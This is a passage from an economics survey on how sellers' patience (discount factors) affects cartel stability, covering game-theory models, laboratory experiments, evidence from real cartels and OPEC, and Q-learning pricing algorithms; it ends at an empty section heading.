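Harrington and Zhao find that permanent failure to collude is possible only if the first seller to raise its price loses profit by doing so. Sellers of identical goods who already price at cost earn nothing, so they lose nothing by trying a higher price. In the model, two patient sellers of this kind are certain to collude eventually.

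### Faking patience

A firm that seems patient may cooperate only until cheating becomes profitable enough. Parilina and Tampieri add changing market conditions to Harrington and Zhao's model. In their numerical example, each firm earns 1 when both cooperate. A lone defector earns 1.4 in ordinary periods and 2 in booms, while the other firm loses 0.3. Seven in ten periods are ordinary. A patient firm, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, can cooperate in both conditions. A mildly patient firm, with a discount factor between about 0.36 and 0.5, can cooperate in ordinary periods but will defect in a boom. An impatient firm never cooperates.

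In an ordinary period, a mildly patient firm can therefore pretend to be patient. If its rival believes it, the two agree to cooperate in all conditions, and the mildly patient firm defects in the first boom. The deception is profitable only if the rival is patient, since other firms would not offer full cooperation. So a firm is more inclined to try it the more likely it thinks its rival is to be patient.

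This makes a strong belief in patience an obstacle to full collusion. Suppose the firms have a single ordinary period in which to learn about each other:

- If each thinks there is a 3% to 39% chance that the other is patient, only patient firms cooperate in that period. Two patient firms therefore recognise each other, and full collusion follows.
- Above 39%, mildly patient firms would cooperate too, so cooperating would no longer prove anything.
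- If the combined chance that the other is patient or mildly patient is at least 63%, both types can cooperate in that period, after which they collude in ordinary periods only.

The belief ranges in the first and third cases overlap, so beliefs do not always determine which outcome occurs. If the learning phase can last longer, faking patience delays full collusion instead of preventing it, because patient firms must wait for a period in which the mildly patient ones reveal themselves. A boom at the start removes this problem, since only a patient firm would cooperate then.

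The exact percentages come from one example and one family of equilibria. In this model, as in Harrington and Zhao's, firms may also never try to collude, whatever they believe. Still, the logic suggests that a member's good record in quiet times is weak evidence of how it will behave when a large order arrives.

### Agreements that do not depend on exact discount factors

A cartel may not need to know how patient its members are if its rules work for a range of discount factors. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium for all discount factors above some level, including unequal ones. For example, three quarries that split the market equally and use grim trigger can hold the monopoly price as long as each has a discount factor of at least 2/3, even if the factors differ.

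When members can see everything the others do, this requirement restricts them little. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for that case, with slightly weaker punishments than usual. Robustness is much more restrictive when monitoring is poor, because players then often need to randomise. A player who randomises must be exactly indifferent between two actions, and a small change in the discount factor breaks that indifference. If players see only a noisy public signal, such as the market price, and cannot coordinate on a public random event, robust strategies generally cannot randomise except where doing so is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. If each player sees only a private signal, and the signals are independent given the players' actions, the only robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round.

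Secret discounts are therefore a greater threat to a cartel that is unsure of its members' patience. The result also weakens the predictions about petrol stations waiting for each other, because the probabilities in Harrington and Zhao's model depend on the patient firms' exact discount factor.

### Impatience for the immediate future

An ordinary discount factor δ treats every delay of one month alike. Many people are more impatient about a delay that starts now. They might take €100 today over €110 next month, yet prefer €110 in thirteen months to €100 in twelve. Economists call this present bias and model it by multiplying all future payoffs by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. A euro next month is then worth βδ today, and a euro in two months is worth βδ².

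Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, summarise both numbers in an effective discount factor:

βδ / (1 − δ + βδ)

The effective discount factor is always lower than δ. A quarry with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5 has an effective discount factor of 0.82, so it needs a constant share of 18% instead of 10%. With β = 0.1, its effective discount factor drops to 0.47, and it would break an agreement to split the market equally between two quarries.

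In a prisoner's dilemma, players with stronger present bias can always sustain fewer outcomes. Chade and colleagues show that this fails in some other games, where the harshest punishment combines an immediate loss with a later recovery. A less biased player gives the recovery more weight, so the punishment hurts that player less.

Present bias also differs from a lower discount factor. They find that, for a given effective discount factor, players with more present bias can never sustain more than players with less present bias, and sometimes can sustain strictly less. The table illustrates this with the closing quarry. For each of its last five months, it gives the smallest share that keeps the quarry from undercutting, if the quarry gets no more than it needs in any month.

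| Type of leaver | 4 months before the last | 3 before | 2 before | 1 before | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Discount factor 0.82 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 100% |
| Present-biased, δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5 | 22% | 26% | 35% | 55% | 100% |

From a distance, the present-biased quarry values its final month almost as much as the month before it. But in the second-to-last month, it values the final month's €100,000 at only €45,000, so the others must give it more than half the market to keep it colluding that month.

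## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists rarely know a cartel member's discount factor, but in a laboratory they can assign one. They have used this to test whether people trade early profit for late profit, but have hardly tested whether the less patient member cheats first.

### How a laboratory creates a discount factor

Experimenters usually set players' discount factors by ending the game at random, a method that goes back to an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in 1978. After each round, a die roll or a computer draw decides whether the game continues. If the chance of another round is 75%, the player has a discount factor of 0.75. Participants usually collect all their earnings on the same day, so their own impatience should not matter.

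Experimenters can also shrink the payoffs, for example by making each round worth 25% less than the one before. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared such methods in a prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.75. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some participants faced a random ending in every round, while others played four guaranteed rounds with shrinking payoffs before the random ending began. Under both methods, cooperation fell sharply when the payoffs changed so that mutual cooperation required a discount factor of at least 0.86 instead of 0.29.

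The methods of inducing discounting are equivalent in theory, but people cooperated most when the game could end after any round. More of them defected throughout when payoffs shrank and the game was longer. This suggests that managers of a firm with high borrowing costs and managers of a firm that may not survive might behave differently, even if the two firms have the same discount factor.

Giving two players different discount factors is harder than giving them the same one, because a player whose game ends early leaves the other without a partner. Fréchette and Yuksel solve this by having people play in blocks and telling them only at the end of each block which rounds counted. In a block of twelve rounds, one player might earn points from the first two rounds and the other from the first seven, although both play all twelve.

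### Paying the impatient player first

Agranov and colleagues used this method with 204 participants at Princeton. They knew of no earlier repeated-game experiment in which players were aware that their discount factors differed.

In the game, two players each choose between two actions. One matching pair of choices gives the first player 6 points and the second player 1, and the other gives the reverse. If the choices do not match, both get nothing. Each participant played ten repeated games with changing partners, and each pair could chat freely before a game but not during it. A point was worth 7.5 US cents, and participants earned $23.68 on average, plus a $10 fee for turning up. The table covers the first twelve rounds of the last five games, by which time participants had some experience.

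| Discount factors | Participants | Pairs that took turns | Pairs in which one player got the 6 points at first and the other from then on | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 42 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 46 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 56 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 60 | 1% | 93% | 6% |

When the gap in patience was large, almost every pair made the trade that the theory of changing shares predicts, with the impatient player earning the 6 points first. Both players do better with this trade than by taking turns. If they take turns and the impatient player goes first, the expected totals are about 33.7 points for the patient player and 6.9 for the impatient one. If the impatient player gets the 6 points for two rounds and the patient player gets them from then on, the totals are 50.5 and 7.9.

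Two rounds is also the most efficient length under Agranov and colleagues' rule, but 70% of the pairs that traded gave the impatient player three rounds. The extra round lowers the patient player's payoff by about 4 points on average and raises the impatient player's by less than half a point. Bargaining theory would suggest the opposite, since waiting hurts the patient player less. Fairness does not seem to explain the choice either, because fewer than 5% of participants in this group mentioned it when describing their choices.

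Even a small gap in patience helped players coordinate. When both had a discount factor of 0.3, each badly wanted the 6 points in the first round, since there was a 70% chance that no later round would count. One in ten of their conversations ended without agreement. When the discount factors were 0.4 and 0.3, fewer than 1% did, and pairs failed to match in the first round significantly less often. The less patient player went first in 85% of agreements to take turns, and got the 6 points in 81% of agreements to give them to one player in the first round only. In repeated-game theory, equal players usually have many equally good agreements and no way to pick one, but here the difference in patience gave them a way to choose who went first.

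Players kept most of their agreements. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, 96% of pairs planned a trade and 93% carried one out, and Agranov and colleagues report no deviations from agreed trades. Agreements to take turns were less secure when both players were impatient. One player broke the agreement in the first two rounds in seven pairs with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.3 and in seven with 0.4 and 0.3, or roughly one in ten of the pairs that had agreed to take turns. The partner retaliated in the next round in 11 of these 14 cases. There are too few cases to show whether the less patient player tends to break a deal, especially since half involved equally patient players.

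### Why this is an easier test than a cartel

Agranov and colleagues use a coordination game, which gives players much less reason to cheat than a cartel gives its members. A quarry that undercuts its partner almost doubles its profit that month. In the coordination game, a player who is due to get 1 point and switches actions alone gets nothing. Any sequence of matching choices is therefore an equilibrium, even for players who care only about the current round. Patience affects when each player wants to earn the 6 points, but no player needs a minimum share to keep from cheating.

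Players also gave up little by repaying their partners. For a player with a discount factor of 0.3 who had collected 6 points in each of the first three rounds, the fourth round had only a 2.7% chance of counting. Holding out for the 6 points in that round would have gained this player at most about one cent on average, and only if the partner gave in. An impatient cartel member in the same position could still gain a lot by undercutting the others.

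The results show that people with different discount factors can recognise a profitable trade over time, agree on it and carry it out when nobody gains much by cheating. The results are closer to Liu's price leadership, where the impatient firm eventually gives up its whole share, than to Obara and Zincenko's agreements, where the impatient firm must keep a minimum share forever. The results cannot show whether a patient person would concede a large enough share to stop an impatient one from cheating.

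### Patience when cheating pays

The evidence on cheating comes from prisoner's dilemmas in which both players have the same discount factor. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played against changing partners. Once they had some experience, they cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games, 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and 37% when it was three quarters.

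He also tested the critical discount factor, using two similar sets of payoffs. The incentive constraint required a discount factor of 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. When the discount factor was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second, as theory predicts. Yet even with a discount factor of 0.75, well above both thresholds, both players cooperated in only 21% and 26% of rounds, respectively. So enough patience makes cooperation possible but not likely, perhaps because each player also has to trust the other to cooperate.

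Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, relied on participants' own impatience. Participants made all their decisions in one session but received the payoffs round by round, either weekly or monthly. They cooperated more when paid weekly, doing so in 83% of first rounds compared with 71% when paid monthly. Delaying the first monthly payment by a month also raised cooperation. This is what one would expect if present bias makes people cheat, since the delay means the gain from cheating no longer arrives immediately.

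With these payoffs, cooperation required a discount factor of only 0.44, and the average participant's was about 0.87 over a month. Under the simple theory, it should therefore not have mattered whether payments were weekly or monthly, but people cooperated less as future payoffs lost value, even when those payoffs were still valuable enough to support cooperation. Natural differences in patience had a less clear effect, since participants who measured as more patient did not reliably cooperate more than others in the same group.

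In related work, Kölle and Lauer (2024) studied cooperation whose benefits arrive late. According to *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026), they found that delay reduces cooperation through three mechanisms, including individual impatience.

In experiments that resemble markets, the discount factor has a weaker effect on collusion. Dal Bó summarises a 1993 experiment by Feinberg and Husted in which pairs of sellers colluded only slightly more with a higher discount factor. *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* covers markets of two, three and four firms. Prices were lower with more firms, but a higher discount rate did not reduce collusion any further.

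### Known endings

Dal Bó also compared random endings with known ones. With a three-quarters chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, so he had other participants play games of exactly four rounds.

| Share of players who cooperated | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Known ending after four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

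In the last round of the game with a fixed number of rounds, people cooperated about as rarely as in a single-round game. Knowing when the game would end reduced cooperation even at the start, but cooperation did not unravel completely, contrary to what backward induction predicts.

The result can reverse when players can react almost at once. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015), 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. In games that lasted 60 seconds on average, players spent about two thirds of the time cooperating whether the ending was known or random. In games that averaged 20 seconds, they cooperated 63% of the time with a known ending and 52% with a random one.

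Players defected near a known end, but they did so later as they gained experience. In the 60-second games, cooperation ended on average 18 seconds before the finish in the first six games and 7 seconds before it in the last five. But in Dal Bó's slower games, people learned to defect as they gained experience with a known ending. Quick reactions explain much of the difference. In the short games with a known ending, a cooperator who met a defector stopped cooperating after about 1.4 seconds on average, so the defector earned only about 3 points, while two players who cooperated throughout would have earned 20 each.

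Bigoni and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation in short random games to slower learning. Some of these games end after a few seconds, before players have had time to benefit from cooperating, so they take longer to discover that it is worthwhile. Another group played games of varying length but knew each length in advance. By comparing this group with the others, Bigoni and colleagues concluded that not knowing the length slowed learning more than the variation in length did.

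A known end date may therefore do little harm to a cartel whose members see each other's prices immediately, and more harm to one that discovers price cuts slowly. But the games had only two players and lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average, so they are a rough guide to a cartel that knows it will break up next year.

### Facing a partner that is certain to retaliate

In most experiments, a player who defects may be impatient or may distrust the other player. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) removed the second possibility by having people play against a computer and telling them that it used grim trigger. With the payoffs used, a player who wants to earn as much as possible on average should always cooperate if the discount factor is above 0.5 and always defect if it is below.

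One hundred students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.7. The students cooperated in 10% of first rounds when the discount factor was 0.1 and in 76% when it was 0.7, a much steeper rise than is usual between two people. But at 0.4, where defecting was the better choice, more than half of both groups still cooperated. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time. About half of each group tried at least once to cooperate after defecting, which could only lose them points against this opponent.

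Many people also cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, hoping to do so in the last round, although the chance of another round never changed. About 78% of the students and 69% of the online workers did this at least once, and it became more common with experience. They treated a constant discount factor as if it fell over time. A cartel member might likewise cheat because it feels that the cartel has lasted long enough, even if the cartel's prospects haven't changed.

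Duffy and colleagues also measured how patient people were outside the game. Among participants who scored low on a test of reflective thinking, the more patient ones cooperated more in first rounds, but this was not true among those who scored high. This is some evidence that naturally impatient people defect earlier, but the effect may come from habits that some people bring to any game, since a participant's own patience did not affect the payoffs.

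### Does the impatient player cheat first?

No experiment appears to have given the players in a prisoner's dilemma or a pricing game different discount factors. The closest experiments use players who differ in some other way. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2006), pairs played 40 rounds with unequal payoffs. Inequality reduced cooperation, and the player with the lower payoffs was more likely to defect after both had cooperated. This fits the idea that whoever gains less from an agreement breaks it first.

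In *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, Fischer and Normann studied two sellers with different costs who chose how much to produce. Without communication, the sellers failed to collude. With communication, the high-cost sellers gained at the expense of the low-cost ones. People who can talk can evidently negotiate a concession to the weaker party, but these sellers differed in cost rather than patience, so the result may not apply to members with different discount factors.

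A direct test would put pairs of sellers of identical goods in a repeated pricing game and give each seller its own discount factor. Some pairs would have to split sales equally, while others could agree on any split. The theory makes clear predictions:

| Discount factors | Sales split equally | Sellers can agree on any split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Collusion can last | Collusion can last |
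| 0.8 and 0.4 | Impatient seller undercuts | Collusion can last if the impatient seller gets 60% to 80% |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | Impatient seller undercuts | Collusion fails |

If pairs of sellers with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.4 colluded as often as pairs with 0.6 and 0.6 once they could choose the split, that would support Obara and Zincenko's claim that only the average discount factor matters. If the unequal pairs colluded less often, the experimenters could check whether the patient sellers had offered too little. A version in which each seller knew only its own discount factor would test Maor and Solan's prediction that two players who are both patient enough to cooperate can fail to do so when neither knows how patient the other is.

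In such an experiment, the impatient seller would have almost no reason to take later rounds seriously, because with a discount factor of 0.4 the fifth round has a 2.6% chance of counting. And a seller who undercuts in the third round may only be guessing that the game is about to end. Having each participant also play against a computer that always retaliates would help separate impatience from distrust, and repeating the experiment with several discount factors would show how much of the undercutting is guesswork.

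## Evidence from real cartels

Economists cannot observe a firm's discount factor, and the return the firm demands on new investments captures only part of it. To study whether impatience breaks up cartels, they therefore use proxies, mainly market interest rates and signs of financial distress.

Cartels are also hard to observe because most of the data come from those that the authorities caught. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, note that such samples are less likely to include very short-lived cartels. A group that collapsed within months because one member was too impatient may never have attracted attention. Even the end of a known cartel can be unclear. Two producers of organic peroxides, a group of industrial chemicals, thought tensions around 1992 had ended one agreement and led to another, while a third thought the same agreement had continued but worked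 poorly for a while.

### Members that cannot pay their interest

Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted about eight years on average. Some ended because the authorities stepped in without any member coming forward. Others died what Levenstein and Suslow call a natural death, because members cheated, outsiders took too much of the market, or a member reported the cartel in return for leniency. They include leniency applications because a firm that applies has decided it no longer gains by staying.

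Firms seem to weigh future profits when they decide whether to report a cartel. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over its part in the vitamin cartels, reported a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because a large producer had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

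To measure impatience, Levenstein and Suslow calculated each member's interest coverage for each year, roughly its operating income divided by the interest it owed, and recorded the lowest figure in each cartel. In about 4% of their observations, this figure was below 1, meaning that the weakest member did not earn enough to cover its interest. In those years, a cartel was 3.4 times as likely to break up on its own as a similar cartel whose members could all cover their interest. The interest rate on three-month US government debt had no detectable effect.

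The size of the first effect is very uncertain. The estimate is based on 29 natural deaths, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 10. Levenstein and Suslow also constructed a measure based on the most indebted member, but their tables include no estimate for it. Causation could also run the other way. A failing cartel earns its members less, so a member might be unable to pay its interest because the agreement is breaking down.

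The estimate also doesn't show which member broke the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow cite a model by Fershtman and Pakes (2000) in which a firm close to bankruptcy destabilises collusion in two ways. The weak firm has little to fear from punishment, so it is tempted to cheat. The stronger, more patient firms know that they cannot rely on it, so they may start a price war themselves to drive it out sooner.

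Evidence from airlines bears more directly on which firms start price wars. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, used data on 14 major airlines between 1985 and 1992 and found that airlines in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, particularly those with a lot of debt. Airlines were more likely to join a price war if a larger share of their traffic was on routes that the price war's leader also served.

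We would expect this if the least patient firm defects first and its closest rivals retaliate. But these airlines were not a convicted cartel, so a price war among them need not mean that an agreement broke down. An airline in financial trouble may also cut fares because it is losing passengers, and even a patient firm would have good reason to cut fares in that situation.

### Interest rates and American cartels

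Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, found nearly the reverse in a larger US sample of 247 price-fixing cartels, drawn from cases that the Department of Justice brought between 1961 and 2013. They measured the interest rate as the yield on ten-year government bonds minus the previous year's inflation. Each extra percentage point of interest raised a cartel's chance of breaking up in a given year by about 8%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 15%. Two measures of financial weakness had no detectable effect.

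These results contradict the international study less than they seem to. The international estimate for the market interest rate is so imprecise that it is compatible with an effect of up to about 30% per percentage point in either direction, a range that includes the American figure. The American measures of financial weakness are also crude. Most members of these cartels were private companies that published no accounts, so Levenstein and Suslow used the accounts of listed companies in the same industry. A local cartel may have had a member close to bankruptcy while the industry's listed companies were healthy.

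The effect of interest rates is larger than simple theory suggests. A rise of five percentage points would make a breakup almost 50% more likely. The median cartel in the sample had four members, and in theory four equal members can collude at any interest rate up to 33% per period. Real interest rates in the sample never went above about 9%, so even if members took a year to notice cheating, such rates should matter only to cartels already close to breaking up for other reasons.

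Every cartel faced the same market rate in a given year, so something else that changed from year to year could explain part of the effect. Enforcement is the obvious candidate, since Levenstein and Suslow say that prosecutors' priorities largely drive the breakups in these data. They have no information on why each cartel ended.

Debt may also affect whether cartels form. In the same study, industries with more debt had fewer new cartels, with a 0.1 increase in the ratio of liabilities to assets associated with about 5% fewer. However, the data include only industries and years in which at least one cartel formed. Firms may avoid colluding with rivals they expect to be unreliable, in which case the least patient groups would never appear in a study of breakups.

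### Average impatience and differences in impatience

A market interest rate affects all members, so the American result tests whether impatience in general breaks up cartels. It weakly supports that idea but provides no evidence on whether differences in patience between members matter.

The international result comes closer to testing the effect of differences in patience because it depends on the weakest member. But when one member gets into trouble, the group's average patience falls as the gap widens. If three quarries have a discount factor of 0.9 and one drops to 0.4, the average falls to 0.73. According to Obara and Zincenko, only the average matters when members can divide sales freely. A proper test would compare cartels with the same average patience but different gaps between members, which none of these three studies does. Busse's result suggests that the less patient firm tends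 to act first, but it does not show that equally patient airlines with the same average would have had fewer price wars.

Most of the international cartels could have offered a weak member a larger share. About 80% assigned territories or customers to their members. A third also had an agreed way to compensate members who sold less than planned. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm well ahead of its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such a scheme were about a sixth as likely to die a natural death in a given year as those without one. Levenstein and Suslow think this partly reflects the trust members needed to set up the scheme.

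So it is puzzling that a single distressed member seems to have mattered so much. Quarry B, which discounted at 27.5% and had a 60% chance of surviving the year, would need only about 6% of sales to stay in the cartel if the others noticed price cuts within a month. Perhaps real cartels take much longer to notice cheating. A firm that cannot pay its lenders may also need cash so urgently that its discount factor drops far below what its interest rate and odds of survival imply. The other members may also not know how much trouble the firm is in, and so offer it too small a share.

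### Vitamins, lysine and steel

Records of individual cartels can show how members divided sales, but seldom why. For example, Ortner cites Connor's *Global Price Fixing* (2007) on the concessions that large firms made to smaller ones in the beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin cartels.

These concessions would have made sense even if all the firms were equally patient, because a small firm has little to lose if the cartel collapses and so can need a larger share to stay in it. For example, if every producer had a discount factor of 0.9 and enough capacity to serve the whole market, each would need 10% of sales to stay. The others would then have to give a firm that started with 4% another six percentage points.

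The timing also gives no evidence that the smaller firms were less patient. If they had been, both sides would have gained by letting them sell more at first and less later. Instead, their shares grew. This fits Ortner's model, in which a leader postpones its rivals' reward, but the model produces the same pattern when the rivals are as patient as the leader.

Competition from outside the vitamin B2 cartel did more to end it than defection by an impatient member. Levenstein and Suslow report that cheating was a problem, but they attribute the breakup mainly to growing exports from China. Chinese producers also ended the vitamin B6 cartel, as their share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. The concessions may have kept members in the cartel, but they could not stop outside producers from expanding.

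The cartel in lysine, another animal-feed additive, also had a clear leader. Executives at Archer Daniels Midland, then the largest American producer, helped start the agreement and organise the meetings. There is no evidence that Archer Daniels Midland was more patient than its partners. The cartel broke up in 1995 after one of its executives, Mark Whitacre, had cooperated with the FBI. An economist with only the dates and the members' accounts might mistake an ending like this for a failure of collusion.

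US Steel is the most ambiguous case. In the early twentieth century, its chairman, Elbert Gary, invited competitors to regular dinners where they discussed prices and production. The company's market share fell steadily from about 50% to about 41% during the period in which the government accused it of monopolising the market. The courts saw this as evidence of competition, and the Supreme Court ruled for the company in 1920.

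Ortner suggests that US Steel may instead have been giving up sales to keep its rivals loyal. Its share tended to fall in booms and rise in slumps, which fits his prediction that rivals need more sales when undercutting is most tempting. But in his model the leader's share drops in a single step and then stays constant if demand does, whereas US Steel's declined gradually. He also shows that a leader with lower costs than its rivals would choose a similar schedule of market shares. The decline is therefore compatible with impatient rivals, with a cost advantage for US Steel and with ordinary competition.

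### OPEC's savers and spenders

Differences in patience are easier to see among oil-exporting countries than among companies, because governments' need for cash is partly public. In *Pricing policies for a two-part exhaustible resource cartel*, Hnyilicza and Pindyck (1976) modelled OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, as a bloc of "spenders" that needed a lot of cash and a bloc of "savers" that had little immediate need for it and discounted future income at a lower rate. They used Nash's bargaining rule to work out what the blocs would agree on.

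In Hnyilicza and Pindyck's model, when the blocs' shares of output were fixed at their historical level, there was little to bargain over, and the price stayed close to what a single monopolist would choose. When the blocs could also negotiate shares, the outcome depended heavily on their relative bargaining power. This fits the theory that members trade early sales for late ones. But the model's bargaining rule comes from cooperative game theory, which assumes that players keep their agreements, and a real bloc that sold first might break its agreement.

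Pindyck's *Some Long-Term Problems in OPEC Oil Pricing* (1978) lists the members of each bloc and their output. The table uses his figures for 1978, which he estimated from the first seven months of the year.

| | Savers | Spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Largest producers | Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Libya, Kuwait | Iran, Venezuela, Nigeria, Indonesia |
| Share of OPEC's proved reserves | 73% | 27% |
| Share of OPEC's production capacity | 61% | 39% |
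| Share of OPEC's output | 56% | 44% |
| Proportion of own capacity in use | 67% | 82% |
| Change in output since 1977 | −9.5% | −4.4% |

The spenders did sell more than their reserves or capacity would suggest. When OPEC's output fell between 1977 and 1978, the savers took about three quarters of the cut. However, OPEC did not set production levels for its members in the 1970s, so the spenders' share of output was not a negotiated concession. Their share was 44% in 1975 as well, so it did not change much over time.

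Impatience is only one explanation for the split. Oil runs out, so a country that values early income highly has a reason to pump faster whether or not it belongs to a cartel. The savers also had larger reserves relative to their output, enough to last 54 years at the 1978 rate, compared with 26 years for the spenders. The classification is also rough, since Pindyck puts Iraq among the savers but not among the five members he says were still running annual surpluses.

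Adelman (2005), in *Oil producing countries' discount rates*, argues that oil exporters have short horizons and high discount rates because they have already committed most or all of their income and depend on a single, risky source of it. He compares them to companies with a lot of debt. He also points out that a high discount rate can speed up or slow down the use of an oilfield, depending on costs, partly because an impatient owner wants revenue sooner but is less willing to pay for new wells. A country's rate of production is therefore a poor guide to its patience.

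Pindyck expected the spenders to become less willing to hold back output as their revenues fell. He calculated that if they produced at full capacity and left all the cuts to Saudi Arabia and a few neighbours, the best price for those remaining members in 1985 would be about 20% lower than if all of OPEC shared the cuts. In his model, Saudi Arabia would also produce more, because its sales would become more sensitive to the price.

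Saudi Arabia made most of OPEC's production cuts in the early 1980s, while other members often exceeded their quotas. In late 1985 it began to raise its output again, and the oil price collapsed in 1986. Economists had classed Saudi Arabia as a patient member, but its share of sales had become so small that it gained more by abandoning the arrangement than by continuing to support the price.

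## Experiments with pricing algorithms and language models

Researchers choose the discount factor of each pricing algorithm in an experiment, so they can compare equally and unequally patient sellers in the same market, which cartel records do not allow. Many have varied the discount factor, but almost all gave every seller the same one.

### How a learning algorithm uses its discount factor

Most of this research uses Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action is best in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. In pricing experiments, the situation is usually the prices all sellers charged in the previous round. Each cell holds an estimate of the program's total discounted profit if it charges that price now and its best prices afterwards. The program mostly picks the price with the highest estimate,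 but sometimes tries one at random.

After each round, it updates the cell for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × [profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose one of the two quarries uses such a program with a discount factor of 0.9. Sharing the market at €20 a tonne earns it €50,000 a month, so its estimate for sharing settles at €500,000. If it undercuts, it earns almost €100,000 that month, but the other quarry retaliates and neither earns anything for two months before they share again. The program's best estimate after a price cut is then €405,000. Discounting this by 0.9 and adding the month's profit gives about €464,000 for undercutting, so the program goes back to sharing. With a discount factor of 0.6, sharing is worth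 €125,000 and undercutting about €127,000, so the program undercuts. With a discount factor of zero, the program counts only the current month's profit, and it undercuts because almost €100,000 is more than €50,000.

The program contains no threat and no agreement. Retaliation matters only because it lowers the estimates for the situations that follow a price cut.

### Learners that share a lower discount factor

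*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Two Q-learning programs sold similar but not identical products and chose among 15 prices. Even though each program remembered only the previous round, its table of estimated values had 3,375 cells. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session ended once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took from about 400,000 rounds to several million.

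With a discount factor of 0.95, the programs closed 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. To test whether retaliation held the prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered that program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

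They then lowered the discount factor of both programs together. The profit gain fell smoothly, to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. This is close to the competitive level, because the coarse price grid alone could produce a gain of about 12%. In this market, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if both sellers have a discount factor of at least about 0.40. The programs' profits began to fall when the discount factor was still well above 0.40, so they needed a higher discount factor to keep their profits up than the theory requires. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) repeated the exercise in 1,800 runs, and the average collusion index likewise rose with the discount factor, from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95.

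In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain rose slightly again as the discount factor fell below 0.35, which the theory of repeated games does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the discount factor also changes how fast a program learns. Once an estimate has settled, new information makes up α × (1 − δ) of it. With their learning rate of 0.15, that is 0.75% for a program with a discount factor of 0.95 and 15% for a myopic one, whose discount factor is zero. The myopic program thus revises its estimates twenty times as fast, which can disrupt learning while the rival is still experimenting.

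### High prices without foresight

Pricing programs with a discount factor of zero, which give no weight to future profits, can still charge far more than the competitive price. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) simulated two such programs selling identical goods with a unit cost of 2 to buyers willing to pay up to 10. Prices settled well above cost when each program learned only from the price it had charged, but quickly fell to just above cost when each also worked out what it would have earned at every other price.

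The difference comes from gaps in the first kind of program's information. If both programs rank the same high price first, both charge it, and each learns only about that price. A program may underestimate the profit from a lower price because it last tried that price when its rival charged even less, and so sold nothing. It then never learns that undercutting would now be profitable. Random experiments lowered prices only a little. Adding the fact that buyers purchase no less at a lower price lowered them much more, and with five sellers the problem largely disappeared.

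These sellers earn more than competitors would, but they are not colluding in the economist's sense. Colluding sellers have a reason not to cut their prices, whereas here a single seller that learned better could profit by cutting its price and taking the whole market. The distinction also matters for programs that do value the future. Asker and colleagues find that a significant part of these programs' high prices is not due to punishment, because prices stay high even in versions where the programs cannot react to the past.

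Patience can also prolong high prices. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that have no memory and so cannot retaliate. With enough exploration, their prices eventually fall to the competitive level, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors. An experiment stopped early would show patient programs charging high prices and impatient ones charging low prices, as cartel theory predicts, even though none of them could punish the others. Calvano and colleagues' programs pass the stricter test because they do retaliate. But the relationship between their patience and profit probably reflects both the value of future profit and the speed of learning.

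### Learners with different discount factors

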